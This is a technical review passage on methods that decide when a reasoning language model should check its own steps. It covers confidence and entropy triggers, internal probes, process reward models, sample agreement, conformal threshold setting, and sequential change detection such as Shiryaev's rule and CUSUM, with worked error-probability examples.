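*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) tested DEER, an earlier rule of this type. DEER interrupts the model, asks for a trial answer, and stops the reasoning if that answer's token confidence exceeds a fixed level. The table compares DEER with letting the model finish, using results averaged over five sets of mathematics and science problems.

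| Model | Accuracy when finishing | Accuracy with DEER | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.0% | 57.9% | −21.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-8B | 64.3% | 61.2% | +30.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 81.7% | 81.3% | −22.4% |

The rule worked quite well for two of the models. For the third, it lowered accuracy and used more tokens, because the trial answers count towards the total. The rule did worse outside these problem sets, lowering the Nemotron model's score from 60.2% to 52.6% on 880 programming problems and another model's from 67.5% to 53.0% on 200 mathematics questions with pictures.

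Min and colleagues added repetition as a second signal. Their method prompts the model for a trial answer only when the latest reasoning step largely repeats the one before, which suggests that the model has stopped making progress. It normally stops the reasoning only if confidence is above 0.98 and the next trial answer is the same, with no large fall in confidence. A fallback rule also ends long, repetitive reasoning at a lower level of confidence. On the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the method gave 60.2% accuracy and used 35.6% fewer tokens than letting the model finish its reasoning.

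Both signals contributed to accuracy, which fell to 53.7% without the confidence requirement and to 56.1% without the test for repetition. The first drop shows that a fixed cut-off can prevent many bad decisions. Without the repetition test, the model also gave 3.3 times as many trial answers, each of which was another chance to stop on a wrong answer. The fallback rule may account for part of the second drop, because every step counts as repetitive when the test is disabled.

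### Reviewing the reasoning when confidence dips

The best results for a confidence trigger come from Zeng and colleagues, whose method reviews an attempt when its confidence dips. Unlike token confidence, their score doesn't depend on which token the model wrote. It averages the log-probabilities of the few most probable tokens at each position. If one token has a probability of 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, the average natural logarithm is −3.5, while four tokens at 0.25 give −1.4. The printed formula therefore gives the more confident prediction the lower score, so it probably lacks a minus sign.

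With the sign corrected, the algorithm works as follows:

1. The model makes several complete attempts at the problem, and the program averages the score over a sliding window of tokens.
2. It records the lowest window in each attempt and sets the cut-off at the 10th percentile of these minimums.
3. The model makes further attempts. When the score of a window falls below the cut-off, the program pauses it.
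4. A prompt with the problem and the partial reasoning asks the model to find and correct any flaw. The program adds the reply to the attempt, which then continues.

The cut-off therefore adapts to the model and the problem, which avoids much of the difficulty of reusing a fixed cut-off on a different task.

Zeng and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. For each problem, they used 16 attempts to set the cut-off and monitored another 16. They compared the method with self-consistency, which takes the most common answer from complete attempts, and with DeepConf, which stops an attempt when the model's confidence drops.

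| Method | Accuracy | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 70.0% | 16.7 |
| DeepConf | 73.3% | 15.6 |
| Rewrite from the last sentence after a dip | 76.7% | 16.5 |
| Review after a dip | 83.3% | 18.0 |

With only two attempts per problem, the review method scored 80.0%, compared with 70.0% for DeepConf and 63.3% for self-consistency.

The gain over DeepConf at 32 attempts is three problems, and much of it could be luck. With 16 attempts, the 10th percentile is the second-lowest minimum, and a new attempt from the same distribution falls below that about 12% of the time. The program should therefore have reviewed only about two attempts per problem, and two votes change the outcome only when the result is close.

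The results for the reviewed attempts are more persuasive. After a review, 65.8% of them reached the right answer, compared with 35.4% when the model only rewrote from the last sentence. Rewriting is a rough stand-in for carrying on without a check, so the average net benefit was about 30 percentage points per check. That would justify almost any reasonable amount of extra computation. But Zeng and colleagues didn't count the wrong attempts in which the model's confidence never dipped, so we can't tell from this test how many errors the trigger missed.

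### Entropy where errors begin

*FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured uncertainty at the point where each error started in Qwen3-8B's solutions to mathematics and science problems. The title stands for "forest of errors", in which one root error leads to others. The study computed the mean and variance of the entropy over a window of 15 tokens and counted the top quarter of each as high. The table gives the error rates for the model's first solution to each problem.

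| Entropy | Variance | Any error | Root error |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 8.2% | 1.4% |
| high | low | 24.5% | 6.3% |
| low | high | 19.8% | 5.2% |
| high | high | 31.2% | 18.7% |

Root errors were about 13 times as common where entropy and variance were both high as where both were low. Entropy alone predicted root errors with an AUROC of 0.64. Adding the variance raised the AUROC to 0.72, and also adding the product of the two raised it to 0.82. Average entropy therefore leaves out much of the information about error in the token probabilities.

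The absolute rates are doubtful. If they applied to each token, a solution of 10,000 tokens would contain well over a thousand errors, but the same authors count about 50 in a typical first solution to an AIME problem. The rates must therefore refer to longer stretches of text. The comparison between rows is more reliable than any single figure.

We can also estimate from the table that a trigger checking the quarter of positions with the highest entropy would miss 44% to 60% of all errors and 18% to 56% of root errors. These are ranges because the number of positions where both measures are high isn't known. Low-entropy positions have lower error rates, but they still account for many of the errors because there are three times as many of them.

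These misses may still be acceptable. At the running example's 20% checking threshold, and taking the rates at face value, only the two high-entropy groups are worth checking. The entropy trigger would therefore be the best rule based on these four groups, even though it might miss half the errors.

Root errors matter more than this suggests. Jiang and colleagues found that correcting a root error reduced the number of errors in the tree by 58%. When they corrected only a later error, another soon followed from the same uncorrected source in 84% of cases.

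When the researchers also inserted a prompt pointing out an early error, the model actually corrected it in 67.1% of cases during its first solution. In later solutions to the same problem, it mostly changed the wording but kept the mistake, or refused to change anything. A trigger that fires soon after the error therefore probably has a much higher repair gain.

Jiang and colleagues also built an intervention for points where entropy and variance are both high. It estimates which next tokens would become more probable after the words "No, I made a mistake", and makes those tokens less probable. Used alone, the intervention raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 70.0% to 73.8% on AIME 2024 and from 61.1% to 62.5% on AIME 2025. These gains are useful but modest, given that the signal predicts root errors fairly well.

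### Marking the weak steps

Liu and colleagues have perhaps the clearest evidence that a score for each step can help with repair, but their score doesn't come from token probabilities. For each question they sampled 20 solutions, kept the correct ones, and gave a step high confidence if it matched steps that recur in them. They also trained a model to predict this agreement, so that it could score new solutions without the right answer. This model's AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.81, and it ranked steps better than every other method in seven of the nine combinations.

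In one example, the model had to find the palindromic number closest to the year in which a magazine's publisher was founded. The magazine began in 1977 and its publisher, a university, in 1886. The model used the magazine's year, which leads to 1991 instead of 1881. Telling the model that its answer was wrong didn't help it find the mistake. When the feedback also marked the first steps as weak, the model corrected the year.

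Across all the MoreHopQA questions that the models first got wrong, marking the weak steps in their reasoning raised the success rate of corrections by up to 13.5% compared with saying only that the answer was wrong. This shows that models fix more wrong answers when they know where to look. The test doesn't measure how often checking turns a correct answer into a wrong one, because every answer in it was wrong and the prompt told the model so.

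The precision of the score also depends on how common errors are. Among the 20% of steps with the lowest scores, only 15% to 22% were right, but the reported figures imply that about 46% of all Llama's steps on GSM8K were wrong. Flagging the lowest-scoring 20% caught 36% of the wrong steps and 6% of the right ones. If the same rates held where only 5% of steps are wrong, a flagged step would have a 24% probability of error. That is above the 20% threshold of the running example, but far below the 59% threshold implied by Theron's measurements for Llama when it is told to re-examine its reasoning.

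### Why the results differ

The studies attach their scores to different pieces of text and compare them with different outcomes.

| Study | What receives a score | Basis of the score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | a step | token confidence, entropy, or agreement with correct solutions | whether the step is right |
| Zhao and colleagues | a step | share of very probable tokens | whether the attempt contains an error |
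| Thoria and colleagues | the opening or whole of an attempt | ten measures of uncertainty | whether the final answer is right |
| Min and colleagues | a trial answer | token probabilities of the answer | accuracy and tokens used |
| Zeng and colleagues | a moving window | probabilities of the top tokens | accuracy after a review |
| Jiang and colleagues | a window of 15 tokens | entropy and its variance | whether an error begins there |

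Some of the conflict disappears once we separate two kinds of error. In Zeng and colleagues' example of a useful dip in confidence, the model switches between readings of a condition, writing "wait" each time. But a model may confuse a magazine with its publisher, or take the plain average of two speeds, without any drop in confidence. A confidence trigger can work well on the first kind and fail on the second, so its overall result depends on how common each kind is in the test.

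The length of text scored also matters, because a 15-token window can pick up a brief drop in confidence that disappears in the average over a long step. Variance can pick up a sudden change that the window's average hides. This could explain why local entropy was informative for Jiang and colleagues while token confidence over whole steps was worse than useless for Liu and colleagues. The studies also used different models and problems, so only a test of both scores on the same steps could confirm this explanation.

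Training may matter more than model size. Zhao and colleagues examined very small models, so their observations may not apply to larger ones. But token confidence was worse at ranking steps in the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model than in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and in Qwen2.5-72B it was again slightly below chance, at 0.45. The two models with the lowest figures had both learned to reason at length, which fits Althoubi's finding that the link between token confidence and correctness can reverse when a model reasons in writing.

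The studies also define success differently. Suppose 40 of 100 attempts contain an error. A trigger catches ten of the errors, and checks repair five of them without breaking anything else. Accuracy rises from 60% to 65%, even though the trigger missed 75% of the errors. Zeng and colleagues can therefore be right that reviewing dips improves accuracy even if most wrong steps never cause a dip. A developer who needs to catch, say, 90% of errors should measure the share caught and the number of false alarms that come with reaching that target.

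None of these six studies measured confidence in a frontier reasoning model from late 2026. The strongest closed models whose reasoning they tested, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are far behind current ones, and only Thoria and colleagues tested them. This is partly because outside researchers have limited access to token probabilities. They could see only the 20 most probable tokens at each position for those two models, and no token probabilities for Claude models when the tests took place. Developers can make these measurements on their own models, but outside researchers can't check a cut-off on probabilities they can't see.

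## Better evidence for the probability of error

A trigger needs evidence beyond the probabilities that produced a confident mistake in order to catch it. The evidence can come from the model's internal state after it has written a step, from a second model trained to score steps, or from fresh attempts at the same problem. Each source catches some confident errors and misses others, and none gives a probability of error until someone has compared its output with labelled steps.

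### First-order and second-order signals

People often notice a mistake just after making it. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, compare several models of how people could do this. Suppose a person has to say whether something on a screen is moving left or right. Noisy evidence produces an internal value, and the person answers "right" if that value is positive and "left" if it is negative.

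In a first-order model, the same value determines both a person's answer and their confidence in it. Their confidence can't fall below 50%, because a value that favoured the other answer would have led them to choose it. So they can be unsure of their answer, but can't conclude that it was wrong.

In a second-order model, confidence comes from a separate value from the one that produced the answer, with its own noise. The person combines this second value with their answer, much as they would judge someone else's answer. Suppose a person who is right 84% of the time answers "left", and the second value then favours "right" by 7.4 to 1. The answer favours "left" by 84 to 16, or about 5.3 to 1. If the noise in the two values is unrelated, the odds that the answer was wrong are 7.4/5.3, or 1.4 to 1, so the probability of error is 58%.

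The more noise the two values share, the less often they disagree, and the fewer errors the person detects. If the values are identical, the second-order model becomes a first-order one. A second signal therefore has to be accurate and fail on different occasions from the first.

Token confidence is a first-order signal, meaning that it comes from the same probabilities the model uses to choose its words. When a model always writes its most probable word, no other word can have a higher probability. When it samples, it occasionally draws an improbable word, and token confidence can reveal that. But it can't reveal a mistake to which the model assigned a higher probability than the correct step, such as taking the plain average of 60 and 40.

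### Updating the probability in the average-speed problem

Suppose the step that averages the two speeds has a calibrated token confidence of 0.98, so the prior probability of error is 0.02. A second signal then flags the step. In past data, this signal flagged 50% of wrong steps and 5% of right ones, so a flag is ten times as likely for a wrong step as for a right one.

Out of 1,000 such steps, 20 are wrong and produce 10 alarms, while 980 are right and produce 49. The posterior probability of error is therefore 10/59, or about 0.17. The same calculation in odds is

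posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = (2/98) × 10 = 10/49,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the alarm is after a wrong step than after a right one.

The alarm raises the probability of error about eightfold, to 0.17, but this is still below the running example's checking threshold of 0.20, so the model should carry on. With this prior, an alarm would need a likelihood ratio above about 12 to justify the check. Without an alarm, the probability of error falls to about 0.01.

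### A signal just after the answer

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, looked for a second-order signal inside language models. In their main test, Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions with its most probable words and stated its confidence in each answer. The researchers later showed the model each answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and then asked for a second one.

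Asking Gemma whether its own answers are right is useful, but it misses most of its errors. It accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so a rejection was about 16 times as likely after a wrong answer as after a right one. Since 24.5% of the first answers were wrong, a rejection raises the probability of error to about 84%, and an acceptance lowers it to about 18%.

The researchers then looked for the source of these verdicts in the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each token. They focused on the line break after the answer. Activations depend only on the text up to that point, so those at the line break reflect the question and the answer but not the later request to verify. They trained a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, to predict whether the model would accept or reject its answer.

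Token probabilities didn't predict which wrong answers the model would reject (AUROC 0.481). Stated confidence was a better predictor (0.737), and the probe was the best (0.958). The activations at the line break therefore contain information about the later verdict that the output probabilities don't.

But the 0.958 measures how well the probe predicts the model's verdict, not how well it finds errors, and the verdict is wrong for 68% of the errors. When the target was whether the first answer was right, stated confidence did no better than token probabilities, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.76 respectively. A trigger built on this probe would probably miss most of the errors that the model accepts.

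The researchers also tested whether the model uses the signal. They scrambled the internal representation of the answer, which almost completely removed Gemma's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the original activations only at the line break, in one middle layer, recovered about 74% of that ability. Erasing only the line-break activations had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information.

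Kumaran and colleagues also tried to predict which corrections would succeed. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new answer was correct about a third of the time. Token probabilities, stated confidence and the strength of the verdict together gave an AUROC of 0.475, while the probe gave 0.614. The probe reached 0.774 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and 0.862 for Gemma on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. A trigger could use such a signal to estimate the repair gain for each case, though an AUROC of 0.614 is too low to help much.

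This kind of signal can catch a badly retrieved answer that the model can recognise as wrong, but not an error that comes from a false belief, because the model would use the same belief to judge the answer. Gemma was also much better at rejecting wrong answers that the researchers supplied than at rejecting its own, which fits this explanation. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reasoning models use the same signal to decide when to backtrack, but none of these tests involved written reasoning.

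### Probes on reasoning with planted errors

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested whether a probe could distinguish altered chains of arithmetic from the originals in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They generated 500 problems with two to four steps each and altered each chain by replacing one intermediate answer with a wrong one, for example by adding one, multiplying by ten or using the wrong unit.

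The best probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.985 and 0.997. The AUROC changed by at most 0.003 when the researchers kept all versions of a problem out of the training data, and it stayed above 0.91 when they trained the probe on four types of error and tested it on the fifth. The probe had therefore learned more than the wording of particular problems or the features of one type of error.

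The best signal from token probabilities reached only 0.57 to 0.69. But the researchers computed these signals from the text the model wrote after the planted error, so they didn't test whether the planted number itself had a low probability. A trigger that monitors a model's own reasoning could use that probability.

The probe couldn't predict whether a planted error would lead to a wrong final answer, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.53. Goel and colleagues present this as the central problem for monitoring. It matters less for triggering a check, which depends on whether the reasoning contains a mistake, and the probe was trained to detect mistakes. It gave nearly every altered chain a high score, which left little difference in score between harmful errors and harmless ones. A probe trained on final outcomes might do better.

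Acting on the probe gave mixed results. The table shows the outcomes for Qwen2.5-3B's final answers on 65 chains with planted errors, summed over the five error types.

| Action when the probe fires | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to recheck | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewrite the previous step | 21 | 16 | 5 |
| Sample four next steps and keep the one the probe finds least suspicious | 4 | 1 | 3 |

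Goel and colleagues favour sampling because it had a net gain on all three models with complete results, and on Llama-3.1-8B it corrected four answers and spoiled none. Rewriting had the larger net gain on Qwen, but a difference of two answers in 65 is too small to show which is better. Since all 65 chains contained an error, the net gain estimates the repair gain, which is about 8 percentage points for rewriting and 5 for sampling. The counts don't measure how much the same actions would damage chains without errors. With repair gains this small, even a check that detects errors perfectly is justified only if it uses very little compute.

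The bigger limitation is that the errors were not the model's own. *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Chen, Hu and Hong (2025), shares this limitation, since GPT-4o wrote the wrong steps. Probes on individual parts of Llama models distinguished these from correct steps with up to 85% accuracy. If a probe is right 85% of the time on both kinds of step, its likelihood ratio is 5.7, and an alarm raises a 2% probability of error to about 10%. A model's own confident errors are probably harder to detect than planted ones, because nothing in the model's internal computation kept it from making them.

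### Process reward models

A process reward model is trained to score the steps of a solution. It doesn't generate the steps itself, so its score can be low even when the model that generated a step was confident. The score's usefulness as a trigger for checking depends largely on what it estimates.

Some process reward models learn from labels that mark each step as right or wrong. Others learn from how often a model reaches the right answer when it finishes a partial solution many times from a given step. *Know What You Don't Know*, by Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), treats the score as the probability that the final answer will be right.

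One minus that score is not the probability of error. It could be high for a very hard proof with no mistakes so far, and a trigger that used it would start an unnecessary check. On an easy problem, a model might later notice and correct a wrong step 90% of the time, so the same trigger would miss the error.

The chance of success also depends on which model continues the solution. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) splits the scorer's error into error from imperfect training and error from the difference between the model used to make the training labels and the model now solving the problem. Suppose the score is 0.80, the first model would succeed 75% of the time, and the second would succeed 40% of the time. Of the total error of 0.40, 0.05 comes from imperfect training and 0.35 from the difference between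 the models. In the paper's experiments, a scorer trained on a stronger model's continuations overestimated the success of a weaker one.

Park and colleagues measured such errors by comparing the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with the actual success rates of six models. The average gap was between 0.10 and 0.28 on MATH500 and between 0.24 and 0.51 on AIME problems, mostly because the scores were too high. Standard corrections adjust all scores in the same way, so they can't fix scores that are far too high on some problems and about right on others. Retraining the scorer's last layer on continuations by the model in question reduced the gaps to at most 0.15 on MATH500 and 0.10 on AIME. The AIME figure is less impressive than it looks, because some of the models almost never solved those problems, and a score that is always near zero would be well calibrated for them.

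The same scorer is much better at predicting whether a step is right. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested it on 16,548 steps labelled by people. After they calibrated it on 100 solutions, its AUROC was 0.954 and the average gap between predicted and observed accuracy was 0.012. A 26-billion-parameter model from their company had a slightly higher AUROC of 0.972. These are among the best results for any source of evidence about individual steps.

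However, the calibration didn't hold for harder problems. The company's model had been calibrated on answers to problems of mixed difficulty. It gave answers to hard problems an average 28% chance of being right, but only 17% were. It was also overconfident about programs. Only 74% of those it scored above 0.9 passed their tests, probably because a model that reads a program without running it can miss the same unusual case as the model that wrote it.

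A scorer can also rank steps well but still accept most of the wrong ones. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, by Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), reports how often five scorers accept right steps and flag wrong ones on the PRMBench test. The last two columns follow from these rates, assuming a 2% prior probability of error.

| Scorer | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Probability of error after a flag |
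|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% | 6.6 | 12% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 4.7 | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% | 3.4 | 6% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% | 3.0 | 6% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% | 1.5 | 3% |

Agrawal and colleagues trace the missed errors partly to the training data. In one widely used set, 73% of the labelled steps are correct, so a scorer can do well in training by accepting steps that are fluent and locally plausible. They instead trained a scorer to compare correct and incorrect versions of the next step, which reduced the share of wrong steps accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%.

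They consider accepting a wrong step the worse mistake, which makes sense when a scorer chooses between complete solutions. When a scorer triggers checks instead, false alarms matter more if errors are rare. GenPRM-7B catches more than twice as many wrong steps as Qwen-PRM-7B, but it also flags nearly half of the correct steps, so its flags are very weak evidence of an error.

Taking the plain average of two speeds reads fluently and looks plausible as a single step, so a scorer with this bias could easily accept it. A scorer whose training data included this mistake could flag it, even if the first model was very confident. Process reward models are therefore most useful for errors that are well represented in their labels, and least useful for misconceptions shared by the people or models who made those labels.

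Some newer scorers report how reliable each score is. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes one that gives a range of plausible success rates instead of a single number, so that three successes in four continuations count as weaker evidence than 75 in 100. This range is useful when the model can gather more evidence before deciding whether to check. It makes no difference to a single decision to check now or never, because the expected gain from checking is linear in the probability of error and so depends only on the average of that probability.

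### Agreement among samples

A model can also solve the problem several times and compare the answers. If it makes a slip in one attempt, the others will usually disagree. The attempts should start from the question, or at least from before the doubtful step, because continuations that start after a mistake tend to build on it.

Agreement between a model's answers doesn't reveal an error when the model makes the same mistake every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls these self-consistent errors and finds that they stay as common or become more common as models get larger. All four types of detector tested had clear weaknesses on these errors, including types that don't rely on agreement. Adding a probe that uses a second model improved detection.

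Suppose 90% of problems are ordinary, meaning that each attempt is right 95% of the time and the wrong answers all differ. The other 10% are traps, on which 95% of attempts give the same wrong answer. A single answer has a 14% probability of error. If five attempts agree, the probability falls to 10%, because almost all the remaining errors are on traps. If 20 attempts agree, it is still 10%, because the model is equally consistent on both kinds of problem.

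Attempts sampled independently on a given problem still aren't independent evidence about whether the answer is true, because they all come from the same model. Varying the prompt can help. For example, asking the model to assume a road of 120 km may expose the error in the average-speed problem, even if 20 ordinary attempts all give 50 km/h. Using a different model also helps if it learned different misconceptions. Several full attempts usually take more computation than checking one step, so using them to decide whether to check makes sense only if the check itself takes a lot of computation or the answer is very valuable.

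### Combining signals that overlap

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several signals is valid only if the signals are independent of each other, both when there is an error and when there isn't. In the average-speed problem, one alarm with a ratio of 10 raised the probability of error from 2% to 17%. A second alarm with the same ratio would raise it to 67% (odds of 100 to 49) if the two alarms were independent in this way.

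Multiplication is correct only if the two signals are independent among right steps and also among wrong ones. Suppose both react to unfamiliar wording. Among steps where the first signal raises an alarm, the second also does so for 80% of the wrong ones and 40% of the right ones. The first signal raises an alarm on 10 wrong steps and 49 right ones, so about 8 wrong steps and 20 right ones have both alarms. The probability of error for a step with both alarms is therefore about 29%, less than half of the 67% from multiplication.

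The second alarm has a ratio of 10 on its own, but after the first alarm it multiplies the odds of error by only 2, which raises the probability from 17% to 29%. Using the full ratio of 10 would inflate the probability to 67%. If the second alarm were an exact copy of the first, the probability would stay at 17%. In the running example, the model should check at both 29% and 67%. But with Theron's Llama and the instruction to re-examine, where the threshold was about 59%, the inflated figure would trigger a harmful check.

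Signals from inside one model often overlap in this way. In Kumaran and colleagues' main test, the probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the model's later verdict and at 0.60 with its stated confidence. Counting all three as independent would greatly overstate the evidence. The probe's score correlated at only 0.21 with token probability, so combining those two is more promising.

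A safer method is to use labelled steps to fit one formula that predicts errors from all the signals together. Such a formula gives little extra weight to a signal that repeats another. The labels need to come from the same model and similar problems, because the signals and their overlap can change with a different model or type of problem.

### Setting the level on held-out data

If the combined probability is calibrated, the resources checking uses and the effects it has determine the threshold. If it isn't, a developer can choose a cut-off by trying different values on labelled problems that weren't used to build the score. If there are only a few such problems, the best-looking value may look best by chance.

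*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) allows for this with a method called risk control, which it applies to stopping rather than checking. The model answers once its score rises above an upper threshold, and gives up if the score falls below a rising lower threshold. The user chooses a tolerable risk ε, such as the share of problems on which the model stops early with a wrong answer, and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails.

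The program measures the risk of each candidate threshold on the held-out problems, adds a correction for the size of the sample, and discards every threshold whose corrected risk exceeds ε. Of those that remain, it picks the one that wastes the least computation. The guarantee is

P(R ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

where R is the true risk and the probability is over the random choice of held-out problems.

A simple correction based on Hoeffding's inequality, with δ = 0.1, adds 15 percentage points to the measured risk for 50 problems and 3.4 for 1,000. In tests with Qwen3-8B on AIME problems, Wang and colleagues used 50 held-out problems and repeated the split 40 times. With thresholds chosen without a correction, the risk on new problems often exceeded the tolerated level, while corrected thresholds consistently kept it below that level.

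The guarantee covers only the average over all problems. If the model stops early on just 10% of problems, a tolerance of 5% allows half of those early answers to be wrong. As with Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm, the model can also meet the tolerance overall while exceeding it on one kind of problem.

The proof assumes that new problems resemble the held-out ones. Thresholds chosen on AIME also kept the risk below its target on a set of science questions, but the proof doesn't guarantee this. When the held-out reasoning was shorter than the new reasoning, the rule for giving up became less reliable. The method also assumes that risk moves in one direction as a threshold rises, and that adding the lower threshold doesn't increase the risk from the upper one.

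For checks, the assumption about direction holds for missed errors but not for final accuracy. On a fixed set of written steps, raising the checking threshold never reduces the number of errors that go unchecked, so a developer can use risk control to limit them. Final accuracy can fall when the threshold moves in either direction, because too many checks damage correct steps and too few leave errors in place. Checks also change the steps that follow, so the developer should measure the risk by running the whole system at each candidate threshold.

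Such measurements are slow when errors are rare, because they require many labelled steps. At an error rate of 2%, 500 labelled steps contain about ten errors. If the trigger misses three of them, the true share of missed errors could be from about 7% to 65%, even if the errors are independent. Labelling more of the suspicious steps would find more errors per label, but the developer would then have to weight the results to match ordinary use. The developer would also still need a random sample of the confident steps to learn how many errors the trigger misses.

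## When an error can begin at any step

The formula for a single check takes the probability of error as given. In a long solution, this probability changes with every step, because each step could introduce a mistake and also provides evidence about whether earlier steps were correct. If a model has a 2% chance of going wrong at each step, 64% of its 50-step solutions contain at least one mistake.

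Engineers met the same problem in factories, where a machine can drift out of adjustment at any time and an inspector sees only its products. In 1963 the mathematician Albert Shiryaev solved a version in which a change begins at an unknown moment, with the same chance at every moment, and then persists. This fits reasoning fairly well if we treat the first wrong step in a model's solution as the change.

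### Updating the probability after every step

Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, give the update in two parts. Let p be the probability of error after the latest step, starting from zero, and let r be the chance that a step goes wrong when everything before it is right. Before anyone looks at the next step, the probability of error rises to

q = p + (1 − p)·r,

because either the solution already contained an error or the new step introduces one. The evidence from the new step then changes it to

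new p = L·q/(L·q + 1 − q),

where L is how many times likelier this evidence is after an error than before one. This second part is the same update as for a single alarm, with q as the prior.

If r = 0.02 and the steps carry no information (L = 1), the probability of error is 2% after one step, 3.96% after two and about 18% after ten. It passes the running example's checking threshold of 20% at step 12. If every step has a token confidence of 0.98, a trigger with a cut-off of 0.9 never prompts a check, however long the solution gets.

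Suppose a detector flags step 11. It flags 50% of steps written after an error and 5% of steps written before one, so L is 10. The new step alone raises the probability of an error from 18% to 20%, and the flag then raises it to 71%. The same flag on the first step would give a probability of only 17%, as in the average-speed problem.

This assumes nothing had examined the first ten steps. If the detector had examined them all without raising a flag, that would be evidence too, because a step without a flag has an L of 0.50/0.95, or 0.53.

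| Evidence from the first ten steps | Probability of error after step 10 | After a flag at step 11 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 71% |
| The detector examined every step and flagged none | 2% | 31% |

In the second case, the probability of error settles at about 2.3% and stays there until a flag appears. The rule therefore works like a timer only when the evidence is very weak. With r at 0.02, the probability can pass 20% without any flags only if L for an unflagged step is above about 0.91. A detector that flags 5% of sound steps and 13% of steps after an error is weak enough to meet this condition.

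### Why the best alarm is a threshold

Shiryaev judged alarm rules by their average delay and their probability of a false alarm. The delay is the number of steps from the error to the alarm, or zero if the alarm comes first. A false alarm is one raised before any error has occurred. He proved that, among all rules that keep the false-alarm probability within a given limit, the one with the shortest average delay raises the alarm when p first reaches a fixed level.

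The proof measures delay and false alarms on the same scale, counting each step of delay as a loss of 1 and a false alarm as a loss of λ. If p is the probability that an error has already occurred, raising the alarm now has an expected loss of λ(1 − p), which falls linearly to zero at p = 1. Waiting has an expected loss of p for the coming step, plus whatever the best rule would lose after that. Earlier evidence affects these losses only through p, so the decision can depend on p alone.

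The loss from waiting is a concave curve, which never dips below a straight line between two of its points, because learning which of two situations you are in can only reduce the expected loss. Waiting is better at p = 0, where an alarm would be false, and the alarm is better at p = 1. If the alarm is at least as good as waiting at some value of p, the curve can't dip below the straight line between that point and p = 1. The alarm is therefore the better choice at every higher p, so the best rule is a threshold.

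If the steps give no information about whether an error has begun, we can calculate the alarm threshold by hand. Let p be the probability that an error has already begun, r the chance that one begins at the next step if none has yet, and λ the number of steps of delay that are as bad as one false alarm. Waiting one more step adds p to the expected delay and lowers the chance of a false alarm by (1 − p)·r, so the alarm should come once p/(1 − p) reaches λ·r. If r is 0.02 and λ is 12.5, the threshold is p = 0.20. Informative steps raise the threshold, because the next step might show whether an error has begun.

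If an alarm is raised only when p, the probability that an error has already begun, is at least A, then the probability that the alarm is false is at most 1 − A. A threshold of 0.20 therefore allows up to 80% of alarms to be false, and limiting false alarms to 5% requires a threshold of about 0.95. If the chance of an error beginning at each step, r, is 0.02 and there is no other evidence, p takes 149 steps to reach 0.95.

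Evidence makes the wait much shorter. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated measurements whose average shifts by one standard deviation, with a 1% chance of the shift at each measurement. The average delay in detecting the shift was 6.9 measurements when 12% of alarms were false, 13.9 at 0.56% and 18.6 at 0.056%. Making false alarms ten times rarer added about five measurements to the delay.

### CUSUM and the shortest possible delay

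Shiryaev's rule requires an estimate of r. The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, does without one. It keeps a running total W, and each step changes it to

W = max(0, W + ln L).

CUSUM raises an alarm when its running total, W, reaches a chosen level. Evidence of an error raises the total and evidence of sound reasoning lowers it, but never below zero, so a long stretch of sound reasoning can't offset evidence of a later mistake. A flag from the detector above adds 2.30 and a step without one subtracts 0.64. At a level of ln 100, or 4.61, two flags in a row trigger an alarm. Uninformative steps add nothing, so a solution's length alone never triggers a check.

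A confidence cut-off resembles the Shewhart chart, a quality-control tool that compares only the latest measurement with a limit. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, note that a Shewhart chart based on L gives the best chance of catching a change as soon as it happens, for a given rate of false alarms. But because the chart ignores earlier measurements, it can take much longer to detect a small change. Similarly, a run of steps that each look slightly doubtful may never trigger a confidence cut-off.

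In 1971 Gary Lorden found a limit on how fast any such rule can be. He used the worst-case average delay, over every possible starting point and everything that might have happened before it. If the rule may raise one false alarm per γ sound steps on average, this delay is at least about

ln γ / D,

where D is the average of ln L after an error. D measures how much evidence each step provides, and statisticians know it as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The formula becomes accurate as false alarms become rare, and Lorden proved that CUSUM then comes as close to the limit as any rule can. George Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure.

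For the detector above, D is 0.83, so with one false alarm per 100 sound steps the limit on delay is about 5.5 steps. A rule without memory could achieve the same false-alarm rate by acting on a random one in five flags, but it would then take ten steps on average to catch an error.

### How long it takes to detect a hallucination

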